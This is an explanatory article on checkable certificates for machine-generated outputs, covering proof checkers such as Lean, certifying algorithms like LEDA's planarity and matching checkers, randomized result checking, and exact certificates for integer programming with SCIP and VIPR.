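# Proof-carrying code and checkable certificates for machine-generated artifacts

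## What a certificate is and what must still be trusted

A certificate is data that comes with an output and lets a small, trusted program verify a stated claim about that output. The user then doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever made the output, such as a compiler with millions of lines of code or an AI model. George Necula and Peter Lee gave the idea one of its best-known forms in 1996, when they attached safety proofs to machine code. More recently, Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2025) described machine-learning systems that produce a certificate with each result in *Certificates in AI*.

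To say that 8,051 is composite means that it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate for this claim, because anyone can confirm it by multiplying them to get 8,051. Finding the pair takes more work. Someone who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt, though someone else might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The pair could also come from a lucky guess or a known liar, because the product is the same wherever the pair came from.

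The producer is the person, program or AI model that supplies the pair. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects it. Here, the checker confirms that both numbers are greater than 1, multiplies them and compares the result with 8,051. Somebody also has to write the specification, a formal statement of what the output should satisfy, which in this case defines exactly what "composite" means.

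A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. A certificate scheme is complete if every true claim of the given kind has a certificate that the checker accepts. Factor pairs are complete for compositeness, since every composite number has such a pair by definition. If the checker accepted only pairs with a factor below 80, it would still be sound, but the scheme would be incomplete because 8,051 would have no acceptable certificate.

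Soundness makes the producer's honesty irrelevant. If a bad producer sends 83 × 91, the checker rejects it because the product is 7,553, not the number in question. If the number is prime, then by the definition of soundness the checker will not accept any certificate. This is true regardless of the producer's ability or goals, so it applies equally to a producer that nobody understands. However, a rejection proves nothing about the number, and an enormous certificate can waste computing time. The argument also assumes that the checker only reads the certificate as data and never runs it.

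### Proofs, solvers and invariants

Factor pairs work for only one kind of claim. A claim such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" needs a more general certificate, and the most general kind is a formal proof. A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule from a fixed list, so a program can check it without understanding the subject.

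A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write formal proofs for a computer to check. The main ones in this field are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. An assistant's proof kernel is the small part that checks every inference, and the rest, including the search procedures and shortcuts, counts as a producer. The software engineer Langley (2026) concludes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, the proof's contents are irrelevant and "only its existence matters". But he notes that people have to repair proofs when the code changes, and that a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the memory of the program that checks it.

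A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies the formula. A satisfying assignment is its own certificate, but an answer that none exists needs a refutation, which is a proof that no assignment satisfies the formula. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, arrays and bit-vectors (binary numbers of fixed length). Many program verification tools translate the question of whether a program is correct into formulas and pass them to such a solver.

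Systems that run for a long time also need invariants, which are conditions that hold in every state a system can reach. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never equals 7, so "the counter is not 7" is an invariant. But a checker that looks at one step at a time cannot confirm it, because the condition allows 5, and the step from 5 leads to 7. The checker can instead use the condition "the counter is even", which holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and implies that the counter is never 7. The first two properties make it an inductive invariant, and three short checks, one for each property, are enough to show that the counter never equals 7, no matter how many steps it takes.

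Somebody had to think of evenness before the checker could verify it. In *Neural certificates*, Giacobbe (2025) also separates finding a certificate from checking it. He trains a neural network on synthetic runs of a system until it represents a candidate certificate, then uses symbolic reasoning to validate the candidate.

### Signatures, tests and audits

People already have other reasons to rely on things they did not make, such as digital signatures. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature on the sentence "8,053 is composite" can be valid even though 8,053 is prime, because it identifies who is responsible for the claim without showing that the claim is true.

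Testing covers only some of a program's possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), put it this way on a slide in *Lean*: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input". One of lean-zip's main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than two and a half billion digits. By comparison, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an experiment in which an AI agent ran 16 fuzzers (programs that bombard software with mutated inputs) for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. If a test does crash a program, the input is a certificate that the program has a fault, and anyone can replay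 it.

An audit gives the opinion of someone who has examined the artifact. Unlike a checker, an auditor can ask whether the goal made sense, but the reader has to trust the auditor's competence and attention. Audits are still needed when there is a certificate, but the auditor has less to read, ideally only the specification and the checker.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that could, if faulty, let a false claim pass. It includes the checker, the specification, the machine model on which the proof relies, the compiler that translated the checker, and the hardware the checker runs on. It does not include the producer. Failures in the trusted computing base come in three kinds, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

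The checker may be faulty. If the routine for composite numbers doesn't check that both factors exceed 1, it accepts 1 × 8,053 as proof that the prime 8,053 is composite. Lean's developers fixed two faults of this kind within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, this fault allowed a malicious program to make the proof kernel accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. The attack had to run in the same process as the kernel, where more direct ways to cheat already existed.

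The second fault was worse because even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from people who may be dishonest, did not catch it. The kernel skipped its own type checking for one unusual kind of data-type definition. Ramana Kumar used this gap to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a reduced version.

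The usual remedy is a second checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* supports this on the grounds that programmers have written Lean's kernel several times in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. That argument holds for accidental bugs but is weaker against an adversary. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the July fault, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* records that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both Lean's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

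The checker also includes more than the proof kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's substring function that let a few nonsensical lines be displayed as a checked proof of that theorem. The kernel's logic was not at fault. If a user accepts an SMT solver's answer without a proof, the entire solver must be trusted. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5 that could have invalidated the verification of cryptographic programs.

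A sound checker can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean definition that looks just like this claim and compiles, but the statement it defines is false. Its variables range over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

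That slip is fairly harmless, because no sound checker will accept a proof of a false statement and the producer gets stuck. The dangerous slips make the statement easier to prove than the intended one. For instance, a compressor that left its data unchanged would satisfy the lean-zip theorem above, so lean-zip's proofs also cover the compression format. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI system proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups.

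The third kind of failure is a model that does not match the machine or the world. Suppose the checker for composite numbers runs on a processor that keeps only the lowest 16 bits of a product, so that results wrap round to 0 at 65,536. The checker is correct with exact arithmetic, but on that processor 375 × 371, which is really 139,125, comes out as 8,053, and the checker again declares a prime number to be composite.

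The fuzzers in the lean-zip experiment hit a fault of this sort. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. The proofs assume that this code works. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. When n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to about 23, and the program then reads up to n bytes into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error. The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, but no theorem covered the parser, so that was a gap in the specification. Models of physical things have the same weakness. For example, a proof that a car stops within forty metres assumes the friction in the model, so it doesn't hold on ice.

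Users can narrow each of these gaps with extra work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dated the next day, describes how volunteers checked it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Mathlib statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved sound relative to set theory.

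Those checkers read an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the library compiled under Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-cutting bug that Trail of Bits found, so the precaution mattered. Nanoda, a separate program written in Rust, does not need to call the function with that bug.

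### The cost of checking

Nanoda checked the whole export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Producing proofs has historically taken far longer. Langley cites the retrospective on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation. Checking can still require a powerful computer. The Xena post describes looking at Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, and compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

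Finding the factors of 8,051 takes twenty-three trial divisions and checking them takes one multiplication, so hardly anyone would bother with a certificate. For a well-chosen number of six hundred digits, the multiplication still takes a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method finds the factors on existing computers in any reasonable time. A certificate is more useful the larger this gap is, so the question for every kind of output, from a timetable to a theorem to a program, is whether checking it takes much less work than producing it.

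## Certifying algorithms and program result checkers

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred of these algorithms, covering the usual problems of an introductory algorithms course. Each takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, their term for the certificate. A checker then tests the witness predicate W(x, y, w), which holds only if y is a correct output for x.

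The witness predicate W should also be trivial to evaluate, and the proof that W implies a correct output should be simple enough for the user to follow. These requirements are informal, but without them the complete record of a program's run could serve as a witness, and the user would have to prove the whole program correct before trusting the output.

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. For 252 and 198 the remainders are 54, 36, 18 and 0, so the answer is 18. The extended version also tracks how to build each remainder from the two inputs:

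- 54 = 252 − 198
- 36 = 198 − 3·54 = 4·198 − 3·252
- 18 = 54 − 36 = 4·252 − 5·198

The certificate that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is the pair 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 − 5·198, so none is larger than 18.

To verify a claimed greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the checker needs both the division test and the combination test. A claim of 9 passes the division test, but every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so no multipliers produce 9. The combination test alone would accept 36, since 8·252 − 10·198 = 36, but 36 does not divide 198. The user doesn't have to know why suitable multipliers always exist for the correct answer.

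### Yes-or-no answers and the LEDA fault

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. It is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins vertices of different colours. A program that tests for this and answers only "yes" or "no" gives the user nothing to check. The certificate for "yes" is the colouring, and the certificate for "no" is a cycle with an odd number of edges, because colours have to alternate around a cycle and an odd one would leave two adjacent vertices with the same colour.

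With a small change, the standard algorithm for testing whether a graph is bipartite can output either a two-colouring or an odd cycle as a certificate. It colours one vertex red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour each vertex was coloured from. If an edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the algorithm follows the records back from both ends until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge form an odd cycle.

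Planarity is harder. A graph is planar if someone can draw it on paper without crossing edges. In 1991 Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher added a planarity test to LEDA, their library of algorithms written in C++. They implemented a correct published algorithm but tested their program on only a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. It took them some days to find the bug. Afterwards they decided that a program should give, along with each answer, a justification that the user can easily check. Mehlhorn says he and Näher were the first to build a large library around this idea, but he doesn't claim to have invented it.

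Their program already supplied an embedding for planar graphs. For non-planar graphs, they used Kuratowski's theorem, by which every such graph contains K₅ or K₃,₃, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. K₅ is five vertices all joined to each other, and K₃,₃ is two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to all three in the other group. The certificate shows where one of these patterns occurs in the graph.

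Euler's formula shows why a graph containing K₅ has no planar drawing. A connected drawing without crossings satisfies n + f = m + 2, where n is the number of vertices, m the number of edges and f the number of regions, including the outside. K₅ has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so it would need 7 regions. But each region is surrounded by at least three edges, and each edge borders at most two regions, which allows only 6. The hard half of Kuratowski's theorem, that every non-planar graph contains a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃, matters to the person who writes the program that produces the certificate, but the user doesn't need it.

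LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines of code. Its checker for planar answers has 35 lines and works by counting the regions of the embedding and applying Euler's formula. Its checker for Kuratowski patterns has 95 lines. Most of LEDA's network and matching checkers use linear programming duality, a general source of certificates that a solution is optimal.

### Inputs that violate the precondition

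Many algorithms are correct only for inputs that meet a precondition. Binary search, for example, looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. A certificate that 5 is absent is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than 5 and the other larger. On the unsorted list 2, 7, 5, 9, the search can report that 5 is absent and return 2 and 7 as the certificate. The checker accepts it even though 5 is in the list.

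The checker is still sound, because it establishes only that either the list is unsorted or 5 is absent. An ordinary witness proves that one of these holds, while a strong witness also shows which one. For example, an algorithm that colours planar graphs with five colours can take any graph and return either a valid colouring or a proof that the graph isn't planar. Binary search can't do the same without losing its speed, because confirming that a list is sorted requires reading all of it.

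McConnell and colleagues also define weakly certifying algorithms, which need to halt only on inputs that meet the precondition. Some tasks have a weakly certifying algorithm but no certifying one. An example is running a given program on a given input, with the precondition that the program eventually halts. A certifying algorithm would have to halt even when the program runs forever, and the argument that proves the halting problem unsolvable also rules this out.

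Every deterministic program with a formal correctness proof has a weakly certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. Its certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. McConnell and colleagues admit that this isn't practical, since people want certificates mainly for programs that nobody has proved correct.

### Checking without a certificate

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) describes result checkers for ordinary programs, which return an answer without a witness. The checker can use random numbers and call the suspect program on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if the program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the answer in question is wrong. If that answer is right but the program errs on another input, the checker may accept or reject.

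Their checker for graph isomorphism shows why the extra calls help. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one gives the other. Suppose the program reports that they are not isomorphic. The checker picks G or H at random, with equal probability, shuffles its vertex names, and calls the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program's answer matches the pick only half the time. The wrong report would then pass twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover over several rounds, work on the same principle.

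Other result checkers do not call the program again. Casting out nines, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, replaces each number by its repeated digit sum. For 83 × 97 = 8,051, the factors reduce to 2 and 7, their product 14 reduces to 5, and 8,051 also reduces to 5. The test would also accept the wrong answer 8,015, because it misses any error that is a multiple of nine. A checker that instead compares remainders after division by a randomly chosen prime has no fixed set of errors that it always misses.

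In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds used randomness to check the product of two matrices. Given n × n matrices A, B and C, the checker tests whether AB = C. It picks a random vector x of 0s and 1s, computes A(Bx) and Cx, and rejects if they differ. Because it never multiplies A by B, each round takes only three matrix-vector products, or on the order of n² operations.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With x = (1, 1), the checker gets A(Bx) = (41, 93) and Cx = (41, 94), so it rejects. It also rejects with x = (0, 1), but it accepts with (0, 0) and (1, 0). If it picks x uniformly at random from these four vectors, it catches this error half the time.

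If C is wrong, a round misses the error with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C, which has some nonzero entry d. Choose every entry of the random 0/1 vector x except the one that multiplies d. Changing that last entry from 0 to 1 changes the corresponding entry of Dx by d, so at most one of the two equally likely values makes it zero. It follows that k independent rounds all miss the error with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For matrices with 10,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for schoolbook multiplication.

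Such a checker is not strictly sound, since it can accept a false claim. But the bound holds for every wrong matrix, even one designed by an adversary, as long as the adversary commits to it before the checker draws x. If a producer knew the checker would use (1, 0), it could submit the wrong matrix above and the checker would accept it.

*Software reliability via run time result checking* (Wasserman and Blum, 1997) describes a checker for linear transformations that reuses random numbers to save time. For a fixed matrix A, a checker can draw a random vector r once and store r and the product rA. It can then check each reported y = Ax by comparing r·y with (rA)·x, which takes only about 2n multiplications. A hostile producer must not learn r.

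### Self-testing and self-correction

Sometimes a program that is right on most inputs can be made to answer all of them correctly. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes methods that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed for this. Suppose a program P should compute 7x mod 101, the remainder of 7x after division by 101, but returns 40 instead of 39 for x = 20. Instead of using P(20) directly, the corrector picks a random r and computes P(20 + r) − P(r) modulo 101. For r = 55, P(75) = 20 and P(55) = 82, so the result is −62, or 39 modulo 101. Only r = 0 and r = 20 use the faulty value, so the corrector fails for two of the 101 choices of r. Repeating the calculation with new random choices and taking the most common result makes failure less likely.

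The corrector works only if errors are rare, so a self-tester first estimates the error rate. It picks random x and y and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that computed 8x mod 101 would also pass this test, so the tester must also check that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 7 at random points. The user can set the permitted probability of failure as low as desired, but a lower probability requires more calls.

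This is weaker protection than a certificate. It assumes that the program fails on the same inputs after testing as it did during testing. That is reasonable for a bug in an arithmetic routine, but a malicious program could answer correctly until the test was over and then give false answers.

### Proving the checkers correct

Mehlhorn used to answer doubts about LEDA's checkers by saying they were simple enough to assume correct. But *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) examined LEDA checkers with formal methods and reported an error in one of them. Alkassar, Böhme, Mehlhorn and colleagues then set out to prove checkers correct in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), and found that LEDA's checker for maximum matchings was wrong.

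A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, and the problem is to find the largest one possible. LEDA's certificate labels the vertices with numbers so that every edge either touches a vertex labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label of 2 or more. Each edge in a matching therefore uses either a vertex labelled 1 or two vertices with the same higher label. So if nᵢ vertices have label i, no matching can have more than n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + … edges, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A matching with exactly this many edges is as large as possible.

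The LEDA checker did not confirm that the pairs in the matching were edges of the graph. For example, in a graph whose only edges join a hub to three other vertices, b, c and d, labelling the hub 1 and the others 0 limits a matching to one edge. The checker would have accepted the pair b and c because it reaches that limit, even though no edge joins them.

Alkassar and colleagues split the proof in two for checkers of connected graphs, shortest paths and maximum matchings. They used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, to show that each checker always halts on legal inputs and accepts exactly when the witness predicate holds. They then used Isabelle to prove that the witness predicate implies a correct output. Their trusted computing base was still large. It included VCC, the SMT solver Z3 that VCC relies on, and the translation of the definitions from VCC to Isabelle. VCC doesn't accept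 C++, so they verified C versions of the checkers written to resemble LEDA's code. *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl* (Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn, 2014) avoids VCC by translating the C code into Isabelle and doing the whole proof there.

Researchers now prove the soundness of checkers built for a single result. *Machine-Checked Certificates for the Geometric Half of the Minimum Kochen-Specker Bound* (2026), which concerns a problem from quantum theory, includes a checker proved sound in Lean. Its test suite contains deliberately malformed certificates. One lists the same variable twice in a term that still simplifies to the correct polynomial, so only a strict format check rejects it.

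### When no certified answer arrives

Proving the checker correct does not guarantee that the user gets an answer. The producer may run forever or return something the checker rejects. Alkassar and colleagues acknowledge this, since they don't verify the producer. A rejection leaves the question open, as it did with factor pairs.

After a rejection, the user can often try again, if necessary with a different solver. The witness predicate depends on the problem and not on the algorithm, so the same checker works with any solver that supplies the same kind of certificate. Rejections also help the program's maintainers, because the checker tests the program on every run, including on inputs whose answers aren't known in advance. LEDA's faulty planarity test could not have produced a Kuratowski pattern for a planar graph, so a checker would have exposed the bug the first time the test declared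 a planar graph nonplanar.

The objection is stronger when there is no time for a second attempt, as in a control system that needs a route within milliseconds. It is also stronger when the producer is hostile, because it can choose which questions to leave unanswered. In these cases somebody has to prove the algorithm correct, including that it terminates.

In *IsaGraphLib*, Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues (2026) have done this for many graph algorithms. They wrote the Isabelle library, which has about 300,000 lines, partly with large language models. Their proof for Edmonds' matching algorithm alone takes 10,460 lines, while LEDA's matching checker has 26 lines of code. For weighted matching, they list proofs of correctness and optimality but not of termination. Even a proof of termination doesn't limit how long the algorithm can run, so a system with a deadline also needs a bound on the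 running time.

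## Exact certificates in mathematical optimization

A linear program, the kind of problem whose duality theory underlies many of LEDA's checkers, asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. For example, maximize 3x + 2y subject to:

- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 3
- x, y ≥ 0

The point x = 3, y = 1 meets every constraint and gives 11. Adding twice the first constraint to the third shows that no permitted point gives a larger value. The left side becomes 2(x + y) + x = 3x + 2y and the right side becomes 8 + 3, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11 at every permitted point. The certificate is the point (3, 1) together with the multipliers (2, 0, 1), one for each of the first three constraints.

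The search for the best multipliers is another linear program, the dual. Here the dual is to minimize 4u + 6v + 3w subject to u + v + w ≥ 3, u + 3v ≥ 2 and u, v, w ≥ 0. Any multipliers that meet these conditions prove an upper bound on 3x + 2y, because x and y are never negative. By the strong duality theorem, whenever a linear program has an optimum, the best bound from the dual equals it, so there are always multipliers that prove the optimal bound. If the problem contains only rational numbers, rational multipliers are enough, as Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) point out in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, so the checker can calculate with exact fractions.

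By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. These multipliers certify that the system is unsolvable, because weighting the inequalities by them and adding gives 0 ≤ a negative number. For example, x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 cannot all hold. Rewriting the last two as −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −1 and adding all three gives 0 ≤ −1, so the multipliers (1, 1, 1) are a certificate. The proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing involves thousands of unsolvable linear programs, as Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) mention in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*.

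### Integer variables and the VIPR format

Multipliers alone are no longer enough when some variables must be whole numbers. For example, the maximum of x subject to 2x ≤ 3 is 1.5 if x can be fractional, but 1 if x must be whole. No multiplier can prove x ≤ 1, because any weighted sum of the constraints also holds at x = 1.5. The proof must also use the fact that x is whole. Halving the constraint gives x ≤ 1.5, and rounding down gives x ≤ 1. The rounding step is called a rounding cut because it cuts off fractional points.

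Integer solvers also branch. They split a problem into the cases x ≤ k and x ≥ k + 1, solve the linear program in each, and split again where the answer is still fractional. The certificate must record the cuts and the resulting tree of cases. It may be very long, and Cheung and colleagues warn that certificates of polynomial size may not exist.

Their format, VIPR, flattens the tree into a list of inequalities that a checker can read from top to bottom. The file states the problem, the claim (no solution, or a range for the optimum) and any solutions found. Each line of the proof that follows gives an inequality and a reason. The example below, slightly reordered from Cheung and colleagues, shows that no whole numbers x and y satisfy these three constraints:

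- C1: 2x + 3y ≥ 1
- C2: 3x − 4y ≤ 2
- C3: −x + 6y ≤ 3

Fractional solutions do exist, such as x = 0 and y = 1/3, so a Farkas certificate is impossible.

| Line | Inequality | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 0 | assumption | 1 |
| 2 | y ≤ 0 | assumption | 2 |
| 3 | 0 ≥ 1 | C1 − 2·(line 1) − 3·(line 2) | 1, 2 |
| 4 | y ≥ 1 | assumption | 4 |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 1 | 2·(line 4) − ⅓·C3 − ⅓·(line 1) | 1, 4 |
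| 6 | 0 ≥ 1 | merge lines 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 7 | x ≥ 1 | assumption | 7 |
| 8 | y ≥ ¼ | ¾·(line 7) − ¼·C2 | 7 |
| 9 | y ≥ 1 | round up line 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 ≥ 1 | (14/3)·(line 9) − ⅓·C2 − C3 | 7 |
| 11 | 0 ≥ 1 | merge lines 6 and 10 | none |

A negative multiplier turns ≤ into ≥, so line 3 subtracts 2x ≤ 0 and 3y ≤ 0 from C1 to get 0 ≥ 1. Line 6 is valid because the integer y is either at most 0 or at least 1, and both cases lead to a contradiction under the assumption x ≤ 0. The checker computes the last column itself and accepts the proof only if the final line depends on no assumption. A proof of optimality ends with a bound on the objective instead of a contradiction.

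Cheung and colleagues tested certificates on 107 problems with an exact version of SCIP, an open-source solver, allowing an hour and a 10-gigabyte certificate for each. On the 39 easier problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates, the average time rose from 23 seconds to 48, partly because only the slower bounding methods could write certificates. The average certificate was 77 megabytes and took 11.5 seconds to check. Seventeen runs stopped at the file limit. Much of the recorded data was unnecessary because the solver wrote down a bound for every node of the search tree, including bounds that later ones replaced. A clean-up program shrank one 10-gigabyte file to 8 kilobytes because the first bound already proved the result.

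### Why solvers go wrong and how exact ones avoid it

Nearly all integer solvers use floating-point numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits, and ignore constraint violations below a small tolerance. Suppose z is 1 if a warehouse opens and 0 if it stays shut, and the constraint y ≤ 1,000,000z limits its shipments, y. A solver with a tolerance of one millionth treats z = 0.000001 as 0, so it can accept a plan that ships one unit from a closed warehouse. Rounding errors can also make bounds slightly wrong. A solver discards a branch once the branch's bound is worse than the best solution found so far, so an incorrect bound can make it discard the true optimum.

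Exact fractions avoid rounding errors, but they can grow to thousands of digits and slow the computation. Iterative refinement instead does most of the computation in floating-point arithmetic. To solve 3x = 1 with two-digit arithmetic, a solver starts with 0.33 and computes the exact error, 1 − 3 · 0.33 = 0.01. It multiplies the error by 100, solves 3d = 1 to get d = 0.33, and adds d/100 to the first answer, which gives 0.3333. Each round adds two digits. The decimals never equal the answer exactly, so the solver looks for a simple fraction nearby, such as 1/3, and confirms with exact arithmetic that 3 · 1/3 = 1.

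*Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (2019) describes the same procedure for linear programs. Each round computes how far the current solution violates the constraints and the optimality conditions, scales up those errors, and solves a linear program to find the correction. The algorithm returns a reconstructed fraction only after checking exactly that it is feasible and optimal.

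Refinement can fail if the magnified problem is too hard for the floating-point solver. Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, traced long delays and some failures in exact SCIP to this cause. Most of these disappeared when they limited the denominators in the cuts to 2¹⁷. *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (2023) explores another remedy, running the floating-point solver with more digits.

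Graven and Nannicini (2026), in *Solution Size Growth as an Obstacle to Iterative Refinement for Linear Optimization*, constructed problems on which the corrections in iterative refinement can grow exponentially from round to round. This barely affects the usual algorithms, because they need only one extra bit each time the correction doubles. But it removes the benefit of refinement for some quantum algorithms, whose running time rises steeply with the size of the solution.

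Exact SCIP also saves time by accepting imperfect multipliers. Suppose rounding turns (2, 0, 1) in the first example into (1.99, 0, 1). The weighted sum is then 2.99x + 1.99y ≤ 10.96, which falls short of the objective by 0.01x + 0.01y. Since x is at most 3 and y at most 2, the shortfall is at most 0.05, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11.01. This bound is slightly weak but true, and if x and y must be whole numbers, it rounds down to 11. When SCIP derives cuts this way, it leaves most of these corrections out of the certificate. A separate program fills them in before checking, so the checker doesn't have to change.

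On 49 benchmark problems, Eifler and Gleixner found that writing, completing and checking the certificates added 58% to the average time. Checking took 40 seconds, compared with 622 seconds for solving without a certificate. Solving exactly adds more time than certification does. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public release of the exact mode. In tests with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs to optimality, while ordinary SCIP solved 342 and was about ten times faster. Part of the gap arises because some of ordinary SCIP's techniques have no exact version yet. When those techniques were switched off in ordinary SCIP too, the exact mode was only three to four times slower.

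### What a VIPR certificate leaves to trust

SCIP simplifies a problem before solving it, and the VIPR certificate covers only the simplified version. The final solution is easy to check against the original constraints, but the claim that no better solution exists depends on the simplification being correct. For problems with only 0/1 variables and integer data, a separate pseudo-Boolean proof log can cover the simplification.

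The original checker, a C++ program called viprchk, was also unsound. Wood and colleagues gave it a forged certificate for maximizing x + y, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the maximum is therefore 2. The forgery listed the solution (0, 1), with value 1, and cited it as proof that x + y ≤ 1. That solution shows only that the maximum is at least 1, but viprchk accepted the claim. The program also deletes lines from memory when the certificate marks them as no longer needed, so it relies on the certificate's producer for that information.

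A normal solver is unlikely to write such a file, but a sound checker would reject it. Wood and colleagues therefore defined validity precisely, translated each certificate into a formula that is true exactly when the certificate is valid, and proved this equivalence with the verification tool Why3. They did not verify the 4,500 lines of C++ that do the translation, and they used the SMT solver cvc5 to evaluate the formula. Hojny and colleagues point users to another checker, formally verified in the proof assistant HOL4.

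*A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that a programming error can also make the problem in the file differ from the intended mathematics. The conjecture says that if a collection of sets contains every subset of each of its members, then no group of pairwise overlapping sets in the collection is larger than the largest group whose sets all share a common element.

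*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) certified the conjecture for sets drawn from eight elements. An earlier exact run had solved the same problem in about five days without producing a certificate, which would have exceeded a terabyte. Looney and colleagues divided the problem into 38 cases according to the sets a counterexample would contain. The certificates for all 38 came to 14 gigabytes, and the official VIPR checker verified them in 1,970 seconds of processor time, about a twentieth of the time spent producing them. The division into cases has no machine-checkable certificate, so the partitioning program remains part of the trusted computing base, although Looney and colleagues proved the method correct on paper and checked separately that the cases cover the whole problem.

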